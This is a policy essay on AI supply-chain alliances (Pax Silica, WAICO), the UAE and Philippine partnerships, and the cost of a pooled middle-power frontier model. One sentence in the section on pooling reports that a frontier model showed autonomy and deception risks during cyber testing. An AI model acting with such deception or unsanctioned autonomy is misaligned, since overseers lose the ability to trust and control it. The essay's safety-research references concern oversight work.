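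Pax Silica members have received some practical offers. In June, American officials announced a platform called Pax Pass to speed up shipments of valuable AI goods, a training programme with Stanford University called the Foundry School, and $50 million in aid, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Members also get access to shared investment opportunities. But ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible outcomes so far and warns that the group will lose relevance if partners see no clear benefits.

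The largest sum is a $250 million fund that the State Department announced in March for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. Split evenly among the 24 partners the United States had by August, the fund would come to about $10 million each. Private investors might add much more, but they would choose projects for profit and would probably invest elsewhere before Sierra Leone.

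A project in Panama could serve the group's purpose better than the host's. In August, the State Department invited applications for up to $50 million, possibly the same $50 million as in June, to build an AI system for checking cargo there. The system would combine customs declarations, shipping records and other commercial data to decide which cargo to inspect first. Panama's customs service might catch more smuggling, and Panamanian law would still govern its decisions. But applicants had only eight days after the announcement, which favoured companies that already knew about it. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed a winner. Panama should insist on owning the data and being able to correct the system's mistakes, since a wrongly flagged exporter could lose business.

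### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to treat protecting supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Five working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security.

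According to Radar Digital's summary, the State Department's text gives signatories a common definition of what needs protection. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials and production know-how, while "critical infrastructure" includes ports, power systems and digital platforms. The declaration contains no common list of controlled goods and no binding limits on exports to China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). A signatory therefore gains a place in the group that may later write such a list, but no chips or money. That place could become valuable, because if the ten agreed to restrict a type of chip or software, Kenya would be affected by a rule it had no part in making.

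None of the ten is in Africa or Latin America, and India is the only one that isn't a high-income country. Panama didn't sign, and neither did the Philippines, where the group plans a large industrial hub.

EU members were absent too. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that they had objected to the draft's vague definitions, its use of the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign later that week. On 25 November, a Chinese state newspaper still put the number of US partners at nine.

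Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle." That is a fair description of who signed. But governments have good reasons to protect chip factories and ports from sabotage, and it makes sense to start with the countries that have them. The harder problem is that the same group may also decide who else can buy the chips.

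Governments that joined Pax Silica have still set their own positions on AI safety. Digital Watch's *Norway joins Pax Silica initiative to secure AI and semiconductor supply chains* reports that Norway joined to improve its companies' market access and its economic security. Norway later headed the list of signatories to the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory testing of frontier models. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and then signed the Call. Poorer members that need American money more may feel less free to do this. The AI Opportunity Statement already commits its signatories to favor pro-growth policies over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

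### China's cooperation organisation

China has chosen a more formal route. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), as well as Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*).

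Seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Togo, according to Fudan University (2026). That makes at least 36 signatories, 13 of them African. WAICO has therefore attracted many of the countries missing from the American group.

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Its headquarters are in Shanghai. A treaty organisation can hire staff, hold money and outlast the officials who set it up, whereas Pax Silica could fade away if the next American president lost interest. Tanzania may also find it easier to propose a project in an organisation it belongs to than to get the State Department's attention. Members' influence will depend on who controls funding and staff appointments, and China will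 probably dominate both.

WAICO's achievements so far are mostly documents. The Shanghai conference where governments signed the agreement also produced an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The organisation does not appear to have a public budget and has not announced a project of its own with a cost and a completion date. If China gave it $20 million a year, the sum Xi Jinping offered for regional cooperation in November, China's 35 partners would get about $570,000 each, which could train a few dozen engineers per country but not build a data centre.

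China can offer open-weight models, training, network equipment and experience in building power systems quickly. It is less likely to export many advanced chips, because American export controls leave its own developers short of them. Partners of the United States can get better chips and models, but the US government could cut off their access. China's partners are more likely to get models they can keep, though with less powerful hardware to run them on. The Chinese offer may well be better for a health ministry that mainly needs a reliable assistant for nurses.

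### Whether a country can choose both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and then joined WAICO. American officials were alarmed, partly because the country has minerals that chip makers need. Reuters reported in August that they had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they had to choose. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes the letter's warning that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send it or whether the wording would change first.

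The United States has a legitimate interest in keeping American chips from reaching China's armed forces through a partner, but it can protect that interest with rules about the chips, such as inspections and customer checks. Forbidding Kazakhstan to attend meetings in Shanghai does little for security and takes away the country's best source of bargaining power. Pax Silica offers about $10 million per partner, with no guarantee that the money will arrive, and that isn't yet enough to justify the restriction. A government that receives such a letter could offer strict rules on American technology but make no promises about its membership of other organisations.

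### Programmes run by companies

A government can also deal directly with a developer. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. Under its published terms, the company helps a government build a data centre at home, supplies a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country's languages and needs, and helps start a fund for local AI companies. In return, the government shares the cost and invests in Stargate, OpenAI's wider data-centre project.

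This arrangement suits a government with money to invest. Sierra Leone would be paying for a share in machines abroad before it had enough of its own. Poorer countries tend to get smaller agreements that cover only access and training. Rwanda signed one in February 2026, under which Anthropic provides Claude subscriptions for 2,000 teachers, as well as training and computing credits for government developers. At the usual $20 a month, the subscriptions are worth $480,000 a year. Rwanda has roughly 100,000 teachers, so about one in fifty would get a subscription.

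A programme of this size is a reasonable trial because Rwanda can learn whether Claude saves teachers time before spending much of its own money. But teachers who build their lessons around one product will find it harder to change later, and the company knows this. A ministry could reduce the problem by giving some schools a competitor's model and storing all lesson materials in ordinary file formats.

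Companies usually announce the number of users and the amount of investment, but rarely what the service will cost after the first few years, how much notice they must give before withdrawing, or which country's courts would hear a dispute. These terms matter most once a service has become essential.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has the most ambitious partnership with the United States. In May 2025 the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5,000 megawatts. G42 is building the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate a 1,000-megawatt part of it called Stargate UAE. The first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned capacity, were due to open in 2026.

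In return, the UAE promised to fund American data centres at least as large as those it gets at home. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, about two and a half times its yearly GDP. Both governments call the arrangement the AI Acceleration Partnership. In June 2026 Helberg said the United States was working closely with the UAE on the partnership, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

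Microsoft's data centres in the country were already running by then. In November 2025, the company said it had chips there equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. About three A100s do the work of one H100, so the total is roughly 27,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of the combined capacity of the six G7 members other than the United States in October 2025. The partnership is therefore delivering a great deal of computing power to a country of about eleven million people, although Microsoft owns the chips.

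G42 has had to wait for chips of its own. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved a first purchase of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, with security and reporting conditions. The full campus would hold about two million chips at 2.5 kilowatts each, so this approval covers less than 2% of them. Approving chips in instalments lets the United States keep its influence for as long as the campus is growing.

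Different owners control each part of the system, as the table shows.

| Part | Who owns or runs it | Who could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and electricity | The Emirati state and its companies | The UAE |
| Buildings | Mostly G42 and related companies | The UAE |
| Chips | Microsoft, G42 and other operators | Their owners; the US government could refuse new chips and spare parts |
| Cloud services | American companies and G42 | The operator; for American operators, also the US government |
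| ChatGPT and other closed American models | Their developers | The developer or the US government |
| Open-weight models made in the UAE | Emirati institutes publish them | Nobody, as long as the UAE has chips to run them |

The last row shows the UAE's best protection. Its Technology Innovation Institute has published the open-weight Falcon models since 2023. They are well behind the frontier, but the government could use them to keep ordinary services going if it lost access to American models. The UAE also earns something from AI wherever people use it, because the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX owns part of OpenAI. Few other non-frontier countries could afford such a stake. MGX and G42 joined the government's delegation to the June summit, according to the UAE Embassy.

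American companies also depend on the UAE. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion there between 2023 and 2029, and American developers want the country's computing power. If the US government cut the UAE off, American companies would lose a lot of money. This makes a permanent cut-off unlikely, though it didn't protect Emirati users from the June order.

A foreign military attack can also shut down a data centre. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A government that keeps all its essential services in one place is vulnerable even if it owns all the infrastructure there. It should store a copy of its most important data in another country.

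The UAE deserves credit for getting so much. It also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes as an effort to stop misuse and unauthorised transfers. But the UAE's example is of limited use to Kenya, which can't invest $1.4 trillion.

### The Philippines

Income per head in the Philippines is less than a tenth of the UAE's. The United States and the Philippine government plan a Pax Silica industrial hub on the island of Luzon to make goods for the AI supply chain. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) gives the hub's size as 3,000 football fields. If these are American football fields, the site would cover about 16 square kilometres.

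The Philippines has a lot to offer a partner. It mines more nickel than any country except Indonesia, and its factories have packaged and tested computer chips for decades. New jobs would be welcome, because AI threatens some of the roughly 1.9 million jobs in its call centres and other outsourcing firms. But a hub with 50,000 workers would provide less than 3% as many jobs, and a former call-centre agent may not want or be able to work in a chip factory.

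The hub is still a plan, but tens of thousands of people have protested against it, according to Focal News. Critics fear that the Philippine government would lose some authority over the site, a concern Helberg addressed in an interview with Seth (2026), in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*. The subject is sensitive because the United States ran a large air base at nearby Clark until 1991. Foreigners can't own land in the Philippines, but since 2025 they have been able to lease it for up to 99 years. A lease that long would bind people not yet born, so its terms matter more than the size of the site.

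The critics are right to ask which courts would have authority, who would own the factories, and what taxes the factories would pay. But foreign factories on Philippine land needn't be bad for the country. South Korea also began by assembling chips for American companies in the 1960s. In 1983, Samsung licensed a memory-chip design from America's Micron, and its engineers learned to make the chip and then improve on it. South Korea now supplies memory for the world's AI data centres.

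The Philippines had a similar start when Intel opened a plant there in 1974. By the time Intel closed it in 2009, the country had many skilled workers but no Filipino company that could take Intel's place. South Korea had large local companies that could buy designs and risk their own money on factories, with their government's help. The hub will do more for the Philippines if Filipino firms own some of the factories and have the right to use the designs elsewhere.

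The hub also wouldn't necessarily give Filipinos any more access to AI. A factory can supply parts for servers in Texas while the school next door has no internet connection. If the Philippine government wants computing power as well as factory jobs, it has to ask for both. American officials couldn't switch off a factory as quickly as an online model, but a factory that sells everything to one American buyer would close soon after the buyer stopped ordering.

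### How to tell capacity from dependence

No country makes everything that AI needs, and even the United States relies on Taiwan for chips. A country should aim to avoid depending on a partner in ways the partner could exploit. Four tests can show how close a country is to that goal, and the table applies them to the UAE.

| Test | Question to ask | Result for the UAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local staff | Could people in the country run the service for six months without the supplier's engineers? | Probably for Emirati models, but not for American ones |
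| Legal control | Can a local court make the operator continue the service and protect the data? | Partly, because American law also binds American operators |
| Change of supplier | How long would it take to move essential services to another model and data centre? | Fairly easy for models, much harder for chips |
| Local evaluation | Can national testers examine the model people actually use, and publish what they find? | Weak, because the UAE is outside the international testing network |

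It would be better to measure local staffing by how many people can install a model, fix it and adapt it to a local language than by how many have been trained. A company can teach 10,000 people to write better chatbot prompts without leaving anyone who can repair a server. Many of the skilled engineers will leave for better pay abroad, so the country needs to train more than the minimum. If it needs 20 and a quarter leave each year, it has to train about five replacements a year.

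Legal control is hard to get because a server in Nairobi can be subject to foreign law as well as Kenyan law. A 2018 American law can require American companies to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad, and a 2017 Chinese law requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work. Kenya can protect stored data by encrypting it and keeping the keys itself. Encryption is less effective while a model is using the data, since the model normally has to process it unencrypted. The most sensitive records should therefore stay on machines that Kenyan staff run.

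The ability to change supplier is the most important of the four, because a government that can leave is in a better position to demand the others. Officials could test this ability by switching off the foreign model for one day a year and seeing which services still work. If 40 of 50 services continued, they would know which ten to fix before a real withdrawal. For a basic backup, they could rent one advanced chip day and night for about $22,000 a year, at $2.50 an hour. The chip can run a smaller open-weight model good enough for translating forms or answering routine questions.

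A government can use local evaluation to check whether the AI system it has bought works well. The contract should give national testers the same version that the public uses, advance notice of updates, and permission to publish their results. A developer may resist publication, but without it a government can't warn its neighbours about the faults it finds. Rwanda could write these rights into its agreement with Anthropic with almost no burden on either side, and its teachers could supply many of the test questions.

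These tests also help compare offers. Suppose China offers Tanzania an open-weight model and training for 100 engineers, while an American group offers a better model with 50,000 free subscriptions for three years. The American offer would help more people at first. The Chinese offer would do more to build local staff and make it easier to change supplier, provided Tanzania has chips to run the model. Tanzania could use the subscriptions for everyday office work and the open-weight model for health records and tax, unless one of its partners made it choose between them.

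## Pooling resources among countries that are not frontier states

Tanzania would have less reason to choose between American and Chinese suppliers if it could get a good model elsewhere. Abecassis and colleagues proposed in a November 2025 blueprint that middle powers build one together. They define these "AI bridge powers" as countries with their own talent, data and compute, but too little to keep up with the frontier alone.

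### Dependence or falling behind

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without a frontier model has two bad options, which they call dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese models, it depends on a supplier that can copy its data, withhold the newest abilities or cut off its access. If it limits its use of foreign models to stay independent, its companies and armed forces fall behind those that use them fully. A national AI company, they think, would duplicate neighbouring countries' spending and still trail the leaders.

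For most purposes an open-weight backup makes the choice less stark, but the dilemma remains serious in cyber defence and the armed forces.

Safety is another reason for countries to build their own models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out in *Access is Not Safety* that a buyer has no say in how a developer trains its models. Claude Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly during cyber testing in July, and Britain's AI Security Institute said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world. European governments had just regained access to the model, but they couldn't change how Anthropic trained it.

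### What members would contribute and receive

The economic case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it. If development costs $3 billion a year, fifteen countries splitting it equally would each pay $200 million. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

Members would pool compute, researchers and data. Most training text is already public, so the data worth sharing is the kind that is expensive to produce, such as answers that doctors or engineers have written and checked. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also include energy. For example, Sweden could supply low-carbon electricity while another member supplied more of the chips.

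Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This is weaker evidence of available talent than it seems, because nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside those two countries, and the 87 include an Indian-born researcher who has worked in California for twenty years. The partnership would have to persuade such people to move by offering high salaries and enough chips to do interesting work.

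The blueprint proposes a few core research sites, fewer than the number of members, so that enough good people work in the same place. Governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it without asking every member government for permission. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models might depend on how much they contributed. The blueprint sets no date for a first model. According to the blueprint, existing and planned machines should provide enough compute "in the next few years", but keeping up afterwards would require much more investment.

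In return, members would get guaranteed, cheap access for their companies and public services, and more influence over international rules. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the money wouldn't be wasted even if the project never reached the frontier, because members would still have data centres, useful data and trained engineers.

### What a competitive model would cost

Anthropic stated in December 2026 that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, counting every addition and multiplication.

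An H100 chip can theoretically do about 10^15 operations a second, and might reach 40% of that in training. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $174 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. The table shows how long the run would take on different groups of machines if their chips were as fast as H100s and were used for nothing else.

| Machines | Number of chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
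| --- | --- | --- |
| JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany | 24,000 | 120 days |
| Known AI compute of the G7 without the United States, October 2025 | 79,000 | 37 days |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 29 days |
| All five planned gigafactories | 500,000 | 6 days |

Besides the final training run, developers do many smaller experiments, abandon failed attempts and train the finished model further. The next table assumes that this other work takes nine times as much compute as the final run. The staff and data costs are also assumptions.

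| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training run | 69 million chip-hours | $0.2 billion |
| Experiments, failed runs and further training | Nine times the final run | $1.6 billion |
| Researchers and engineers | 1,000 people at $1 million each | $1.0 billion |
| Expert data | Assumption | $0.3 billion |
| Total | | About $3.0 billion |

This programme would use about 79,000 H100s all year. That is about as many chips as the six G7 members were known to have in total in October 2025, and most of those were already in use for other work. The partnership would therefore have to buy or rent most of its compute. Fifteen middle powers could afford this, since a share of $200 million a year is roughly the price of two modern fighter jets.

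The true cost could be much higher. The leading companies keep their best training methods secret, so a newcomer would probably need more compute to get the same result. If it needed three times as much, the yearly cost would be about $6.5 billion. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run would cost $2.8 billion in 2027. If all research compute cost ten times that, the programme would cost nearly $30 billion a year.

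### Keeping up with a moving frontier

Three years of negotiation would make the leading training run about fourteen times as expensive, because its cost grows 2.4 times a year in the blueprint's projection. The EU has committed over €20 billion to AI infrastructure, including the five gigafactories, which are supposed to have at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. That sum is a little more than the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028. The gigafactories will also have other customers, and they depend on chips that mostly come from American companies.

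Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that Europe has about a tenth of the AI compute of the United States and will probably remain far behind through 2030. They hope that distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model, will at least let Europe combine the compute it has.

Training one model across several sites is difficult because the sites need time to exchange results. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2,000 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange everything after every step, the chips are idle 94% of the time. If they exchange only after every 500 steps, the chips are idle about 3% of the time, but the sites' copies of the model diverge. Researchers have found ways to limit the effects of this divergence, though nobody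 has yet demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest frontier models.

South Korea is the best evidence that a middle power can get close to the frontier, since it is about six months behind the United States with a small fraction of the compute. It did this without a partnership, which also weakens the blueprint's case against national companies.

A partnership could probably build a model six months to a year behind the frontier for a few billion dollars a year. But anyone can already download Chinese models that are about as good, so the partnership's model would have to be worth the money for other reasons. Members would know what went into it, could inspect it fully, and could count on a successor. Defence ministries and hospitals might pay a lot for this, but most private companies probably wouldn't.

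### What governments have started

Canada is at the centre of most existing cooperation. In December 2025 it announced a digital alliance with Germany that includes work on large language models and "frontier algorithmic innovation" (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies*, 2025). In February 2026 the two countries launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which is meant to expand secure compute and reduce dependence on foreign technology (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

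Canada and Norway followed in March with the *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026). Their ministers committed to exploring Norway's entry into the alliance, wider access to compute, and cooperation on frontier models that have safety as "a foundational design principle". The Norwegian government's version of the statement uses some form of "explore" five times in about a page and contains no budget or deadline. Both countries show interest in the blueprint's idea, but the statement doesn't commit either of them to building anything.

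Canada will invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere, in stages, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs, and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030. C$1.7 billion would pay for about 19,000 advanced chips, slightly fewer than the JUPITER supercomputer has, and a building to hold them.

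The Canadian developer Cohere is partly a multinational project, because it is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. The companies announced the plan in April (Karadeglija 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*) and signed an agreement in September, subject to regulators' approval (Potter 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). Germany's Schwarz Group is a major investor, but so is the American company Nvidia, which means Cohere isn't free of American influence.

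Cohere's current funding round could reach $7 billion (Potter (2026), in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*). The company plans to invest $4 billion in research and infrastructure by the end of 2031 (Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*). Spread over five years, that is $800 million a year, about a quarter of the programme costed above. With this money, Cohere can build useful products for banks and governments, but it is unlikely to catch up with Anthropic.

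The clearest joint project is LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit laboratory. Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million in September, according to LawZero (2026). It is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor AI agents and stop harmful actions. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero will open a Berlin office and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. At roughly US$216 million, the grant would cover one training run of 10^26 operations and little else. The money is better suited to a specialised safety system, which other countries could also use if LawZero shared it.

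In October Canada also joined EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing programme, which has 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", centres that help researchers and companies use them (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026). Canadians can now apply for time on JUPITER, one of the programme's supercomputers. Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he was open to adding the public supercomputer that Canada is building to the programme. In early November, he and his German counterpart were still discussing how to build on their alliance (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026).

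None of this amounts to a joint frontier model. Governments have found it easier to share existing machines, or to support a company that employs people at home, than to pay for a laboratory that may be in another country.

### Cheaper things to share

Countries that can't spend $200 million a year can still pool other things. The table assumes fifteen members and uses round figures.

| What members share | Total per year | Cost per member | What they would still lack |
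| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A near-frontier model | $3 billion | $200 million | Their own chip supply |
| Public compute, 2,000 chips | $29 million | $1.9 million | A model of their own |
| An evaluation institute | $10 million | $670,000 | Power to make developers fix faults |
| A regional language model | $5 million | $330,000 | Frontier abilities |
| A purchasing office | $2 million | $130,000, plus what they buy | Control over the supplier |

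**Regional language models** are the most advanced of these efforts. Singapore budgeted S$70 million for a programme that includes SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for Southeast Asia that handle languages such as Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, which uses data from institutions across Latin America. Its first version cost only about $550,000, because the team adapted one of Meta's Llama models instead of training a new one. In Africa, the South African company Lelapa AI has published InkubaLM, which covers Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiXhosa and isiZulu and is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

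Norway's National Library and a state computing company are making models in Norwegian and Sámi available for free, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #251 Large Models and Small Player* (2025). Only tens of thousands of people speak Sámi, so a commercial developer has little reason to serve them well. Krio has millions of speakers, but they have much less money. Sierra Leone could share the cost of a model with neighbours whose creoles are similar.

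The cheapest of these projects depend on open weights from other developers. If those developers stopped publishing weights, Latam-GPT's team would have no better model to adapt than those already released.

**Joint purchasing** can help immediately. Since the late 1970s, the Pan American Health Organization's Revolving Fund has bought vaccines for countries across Latin America and the Caribbean, and members pay the same price whatever their size. A similar fund for AI could buy 200,000 subscriptions for ten countries that need 20,000 each. At $20 a month, these would cost $48 million a year, so a 20% discount would save almost $10 million, several times the cost of the purchasing office. The larger benefit might be better contract terms, such as a year's notice before a provider withdraws its service.

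A shared evaluation institute would suit countries with few specialists. Caribbean governments already run a joint public health agency, so sharing AI testers would have a precedent there. Richer countries are beginning to share research costs too. Britain and Canada support a joint project on keeping advanced AI under human control, with grants of up to $1.8 million and dedicated compute for researchers (Government of Canada (2025)). The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million in grants for related work and suggests that middle powers could act as neutral inspectors for agreements between larger states. They wouldn't need a frontier model to do this, and might be more trusted without one.

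Shared public compute works in Europe because EuroHPC's members already had money, engineers and fast connections when they pooled resources. The EU and seven members committed €1.5 billion to one round of expansion, according to The Logic. A West African pool like the one proposed in Bridgetown would have to secure funding, engineers and fast connections as well as chips. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* recommends that Europe also rent capacity in the Gulf as a practical way to diversify. But the Gulf states need American export licences for their chips, so renting there would spread the risk without removing it.

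*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) treats pooling as one strategy among several. The best choice depends on how fast the frontier moves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. Control of something the frontier states need, such as chipmaking machines, is valuable in almost every case. The Netherlands would therefore be unwise to neglect its chip-machine industry to pay for a joint model. Kenya has no comparable industry, so shared testing and purchasing are better uses of its money.

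### Whether another developer would make AI less safe

A new frontier laboratory could give the current leaders in AI another reason to hurry. It would also give spies another place to steal dangerous model weights. If each developer had a 2% chance a year of having a model stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would rise from 11% with six developers to 13% with seven. A pact between the United States and China would also be harder to negotiate if a third group could build the same models.

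Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership wouldn't have to please shareholders, so it could spend more on reliability and compete for researchers who want to work on safer systems. This is plausible, but governments have their own reasons to hurry, including military ones. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that a partnership would not be "safety-leaning by default".

A developer that stays six months behind wouldn't put much pressure on the leaders, so the danger is modest unless the project succeeds beyond expectations. The project's founders could reduce the danger further by promising in the treaty to accept independent testing before release and to obey any limit on training that the United States and China both accept. The second promise would make a pact between those two countries easier to extend to others.

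### Whether members would stay

Suppose ten governments pay $300 million each, and the United States then offers three of them guaranteed access to its best models if they leave. The other seven would then have to pay about $430 million each for the same programme, which would make leaving more attractive to them as well. Members could also use the joint laboratory's methods to help their own national companies, or argue for years about where to put it.

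The partnership could require members to pay several years in advance and give two years' notice before leaving. It should also keep copies of the model weights in several countries, so that no host can extract concessions by threatening to cut off the others. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, survived Spain's withdrawal in 1969, and Spain rejoined in 1983. But delay is a greater risk in AI than in physics, because an AI developer that loses a third of its budget may never catch up.

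CERN is a weak precedent in other ways. Its members share discoveries that nobody can sell directly, and they approved its largest particle collider in 1994 but didn't switch it on until 2008, a gap longer than the whole history of large language models. Airbus, which European governments created to compete with American aircraft makers, is a closer precedent, because it makes a commercial product and state-owned airlines gave it early orders. But its first airliner entered service in 1974, and it didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. A pooled AI project would have less time to catch up, because a model can be out of date within a year, while an airline can fly a slightly inferior plane for twenty.

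Abecassis and colleagues accept that these precedents would need significant changes to match the speed of AI. Their proposal to give managers operational freedom is sensible, but governments will find it hard not to interfere in a project that costs them billions. The precedents show that countries can share the cost of difficult technology for decades, but they provide little evidence that a group of governments can move as fast as Anthropic.

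### Terms for poorer countries

A partnership of Canada, Germany, Japan and similar countries could end up as a third group that decides who gets AI. If rights to use the model depend on contributions, a country that can't contribute gets none. The institutes that developed the blueprint are in Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, although the people who worked on it include a former scientific adviser to India's government.

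The proponents' first partial answer is flexible membership, from founders to research partners, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect the group to start small and grow. The second, from Abecassis and colleagues, is that several governments with different interests would find it harder than a single government to withhold a model from everyone else, because they would have to agree. This is probably true for ordinary models but less so for dangerous ones, whose release any single member might be able to veto.

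Intelsat, the international satellite network founded in 1964, is another of the blueprint's precedents and a better guide to including poorer countries. Members invested roughly in proportion to their use, which let a poor country join with a small share. Intelsat also charged similar prices on busy and quiet routes, so traffic between rich countries helped pay for connections that would never have been profitable alone.

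A model suits this arrangement well, because giving another country access adds nothing to the training cost. The partnership could offer low-income countries these terms from the beginning:

- a permanent licence to run each released model on their own machines;
- hosted access at running cost, with a year's notice before any withdrawal;
- 2% of the partnership's computing capacity, free of charge;
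- the right to contribute language data, testing or electricity in place of money;
- shared seats on the governing board, with a vote on release and safety rules.

With 79,000 chips, the 2% would be 1,580, enough to run 98 copies of a very large model and serve nearly 10,000 people at once. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that share would be worth about $35 million a year, or little more than 1% of the programme's cost. The seats would be harder to get, because founders that had just stopped depending on other governments' decisions may not want to share control over their own. Poorer countries should therefore ask for seats before the treaty is finished, while the founders still need support at the United Nations and customers for a model that many private buyers could do without.
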